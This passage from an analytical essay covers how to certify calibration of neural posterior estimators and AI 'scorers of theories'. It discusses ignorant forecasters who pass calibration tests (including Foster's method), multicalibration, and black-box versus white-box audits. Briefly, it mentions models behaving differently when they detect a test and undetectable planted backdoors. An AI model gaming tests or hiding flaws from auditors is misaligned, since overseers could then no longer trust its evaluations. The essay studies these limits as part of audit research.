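If two scorers agree on every test case, they get exactly the same results on any test that uses only those cases, whether it is SBC, TARP, the log score or a trained classifier. In the running Gaussian example, about 1 in 10,000 simulations produces an x beyond ±5.5. An estimator could return nonsense for those values and the exact posterior everywhere else, and its expected coverage would change by at most 0.01 percentage points. By the 3/N rule, about 30,000 test cases are needed for a 95% chance of including even one such value.

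How much the region matters depends on how people use the scorer. If it answers a million questions from the tested distribution, about 100 fall in the region. But people are likely to use a scorer of theories to assess new ideas and unusual experiments, which may be rare in any test set. If 1% of their questions fall in the region, such questions are 100 times as common in use as in testing.

The average error in testing can still limit the average error in use if individual errors can't cancel. Suppose the average distance between the stated and true posteriors were at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then no more than 2% of data sets could have a distance above 0.5. If no kind of data were more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the average distance in use would be at most 0.1. None of the usual checks provides an upper limit on this distance, because coverage errors can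 cancel and a classifier's score gives only a lower limit on the mismatch.

Bengio and colleagues accept a similar limit in their 2026 paper. They call the Predictor epistemically cautious if it is rarely confident when the exact posterior isn't. At a tolerance of 10%, it fails on a question if it states more than 95% when the exact posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% when the exact posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming that the Predictor converges to the exact posterior on nearly all questions people ask. They say that after finite training it may still be overconfident on rare questions, which they compare to experiments in untested conditions that overturn a well-established theory.

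### Forecasters who know nothing

Tests on real outcomes have another weakness. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can make rain forecasts that are well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster only has to see each day's outcome before making the next forecast, and to choose some forecasts at random. Without randomness, an opponent who controlled the weather could ruin the forecaster's calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

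Foster later published a simple method of this kind:

1. Divide the forecasts into ten bins, such as 30–40%. For each bin, record how many rainy days there have been above what its upper edge allows, or below what its lower edge requires.
2. If some bin has no error, make a forecast from that bin.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring bins where the lower one has had too much rain and the upper one too little. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that balance their errors.

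Step 3 always works because the lowest bin can't have too little rain and the highest can't have too much. Suppose the 30–40% bin has had 4 rainy days too many and the 40–50% bin 6 too few. The forecaster chooses the lower bin with probability 60% and the upper with probability 40%. If it rains, either the lower bin's excess grows to 4.6 or the upper bin's shortfall shrinks to 5.4, depending on which bin was chosen. If it stays dry, either the excess shrinks to 3.6 or the shortfall grows to 6.4. On average, the sum of the squared errors grows by 0.36 if it rains and by 0.16 if it stays dry.

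This growth is never more than 1 per day, so the total error grows only with the square root of the number of days, and the average error shrinks towards zero. After 10,000 days, the expected miscalibration beyond the bin width is at most about 3 percentage points.

In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to nearly any test that uses only forecasts and outcomes and ends after a fixed number of days. The test must give a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least, say, a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that a forecaster without any knowledge can then also have at least a 95% chance of passing, for every possible sequence of outcomes.

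The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew nature's strategy, they could state the true probabilities and pass. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomised strategy does equally well without that knowledge. This is a difficulty for Dawid's prequential principle, which restricts testers to the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed.

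There are several replies, and they protect different tests:

- **Computing cost.** Sandroni's theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but not that anyone can compute it. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a fast test in 2009 that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving very hard computational problems. This doesn't rescue ordinary calibration tests, because Foster's method takes almost no computing.
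- **Comparison with a rival.** Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that a tester can tell which of two forecasters is informed if one of them is. Suppose it rains with a probability of 90% on odd days and 10% on even days. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, but has an average log score of 0.69, compared with 0.33 for one who knows the pattern. However, if both forecasters are ignorant, the comparison still produces a winner.
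- **Knowledge of the distribution.** Sandroni's test must accept the truth under every possible distribution. A tester with a simulator needs to accept only one posterior, so the test can be much stricter. Ranking by the density ratio of Modrák and colleagues, for example, would expose any wrong estimator, given enough simulations.

These theorems are little threat to simulation-based checks, for the reason given in the last reply. A frozen network also gets no feedback between test cases, so it can't adjust later answers to offset earlier errors. Developers who repeatedly tune a network for coverage do restore some of that feedback. The theorems matter more for a scorer that developers keep updating while they judge it on real scientific questions. Such a scorer could have an excellent calibration record even if it had learned very little, so testers should also compare its log score with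 a rival's.

### Calibration within many groups

Calibration can be made harder to fake by requiring it within groups. The forecaster who always says 50% fails as soon as the tester looks at odd days alone. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires approximate calibration in every group from a large collection. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) measures the error as

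max over groups d and bins j of | average of (p(x) − p*(x)) × d(x) × 1[ p(x) is in bin j ] |

Here p(x) is the stated probability, p*(x) is the true one, and d(x) can be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. We don't need to know p*(x), because replacing it with the actual outcome, 1 or 0, doesn't change the average.

For example, suppose a scorer assigns a 70% probability to each of many theories in physics and equally many in biology. If 90% of the physics theories and 50% of the biology theories are true, the scorer passes an overall reliability diagram but fails multicalibration if the two fields are among the groups checked.

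Outcome indistinguishability expresses the same idea as a guessing game. A distinguisher is a test that sees a case and an outcome, which comes either from the real world or from a random draw using the scorer's stated probability. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives the condition that every distinguisher a in a chosen collection must satisfy:

| average of a(x, real outcome, p(x)) − average of a(x, drawn outcome, p(x)) | ≤ ε

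If the distinguishers are given the stated probability p(x), the condition corresponds closely to multicalibration. If they aren't, it corresponds to multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average probability in each group be right. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) proves the link to multicalibration by defining each group as the cases that a distinguisher accepts. If the scorer is calibrated in all such groups, the distinguisher can't gain much advantage.

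Yao and Domke's classifier is also a distinguisher, but a pass shows only that one trained classifier failed to find a difference. Outcome indistinguishability is a much clearer certificate because it specifies the full set of tests and the largest advantage any of them could have.

The number of cases needed grows slowly with the number of groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a single group and bin to within ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence requires about 74,000 cases with known outcomes. Checking 1,000 groups in ten bins each requires about 260,000, if the tester chooses the groups in advance. Halving ε requires four times as many cases.

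For infinite collections, the VC dimension replaces the number of groups. It is the largest number of cases that the collection can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) gives an algorithm in which each search for a violation needs a number of cases proportional to the sum of the VC dimension and a small term, divided by ε². The algorithm also relies on a learning procedure that can find a violated group when there is one, and for a rich collection that search can be the hardest part.

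Rare regions remain a problem because the error formula weights each group by its size. A group with 1 in 10,000 of the cases can't have a weighted error above 0.0001, even if every answer in it is completely wrong. A scorer that satisfies the condition with ε = 0.01 could therefore be wrong about the entire group. A tester can examine the group separately, but the difficult part is knowing to suspect it. Even then, collecting 100 cases from it takes about a million random tests unless the simulator can be aimed at it.

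### Looking inside the scorer

Access to the network's weights could help a tester find such regions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box access to the weights and internal activity. It argues that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Black-box tests can reveal failures, but a thorough understanding of how the network computes its outputs could provide evidence that there are none.

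White-box access also makes the search for failures more efficient, because an auditor with the weights can calculate how each change in the input affects the output and move step by step towards an input that causes a failure. For a scorer of theories, the search could look for data on which two networks disagree most. The auditor could then simulate more cases like those to find out which network is wrong. A random sample of 5,000 cases would probably miss the nonsense beyond x = ±5.5, but this search could find it if the disagreement grows gradually towards that region. If the two networks agree exactly up to its edge, the calculation won't show which way to move.

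Auditors can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find out what information a network's internal activity contains. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier can recover the user's politics from the internal activity, that is stronger evidence against this behaviour than a set of sample conversations.

The same method could expose an SBI network that ignores part of its data, a fault that coverage tests often miss. If the second measurement can't be recovered from the network's summary of the data, and the first doesn't determine it, the network has lost information. Recovering the second measurement shows less, because a network can contain information without using it.

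These methods fall far short of fully explaining a large network. Casper and colleagues describe probes and similar tools as imperfect. The thorough analyses they cite concern networks doing simple tasks, and they call scaling up such analysis an open challenge. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed a theoretical limit in 2022: under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can train certain simple kinds of model with a hidden flaw that no efficient auditor can detect, even with access to all the weights.

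*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for outside testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because such access works for every kind of model and provides evidence about how the system actually behaves. However, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest.

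Internal access can't replace outside tests of calibration, because the weights don't contain the true posterior. But it could supply the assumptions that outside tests lack. For instance, if the true posterior changes only slowly with the data, and someone proved from the weights that the scorer's answers do too, then tests at well-spaced points would also be informative about the points between them. Current interpretability can't provide such a proof for a large scorer of theories, so a certificate today has to rest mainly on outside tests, with internal methods used to look for failures.

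Casper and colleagues recommend a third kind of access, "outside-the-box" access, to information such as the training code and data. Scientist AI depends heavily on this kind of access. Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. They acknowledge that this requirement is hard to certify from the outside, but believe developers can choose a training objective that meets it by definition. An auditor could then inspect the objective directly.

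Their safety argument combines this requirement with the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and they argue that few networks at any level of training loss do so. The probability that training produces one is then at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

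Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments could refute a claim that R is small, by finding many dangerous networks, but couldn't certify it. The bound doesn't cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so a scorer could satisfy it and still assign 95% probability to theories that are true only 80% of the time. Calibration tests would therefore remain necessary even if the whole safety argument were correct.
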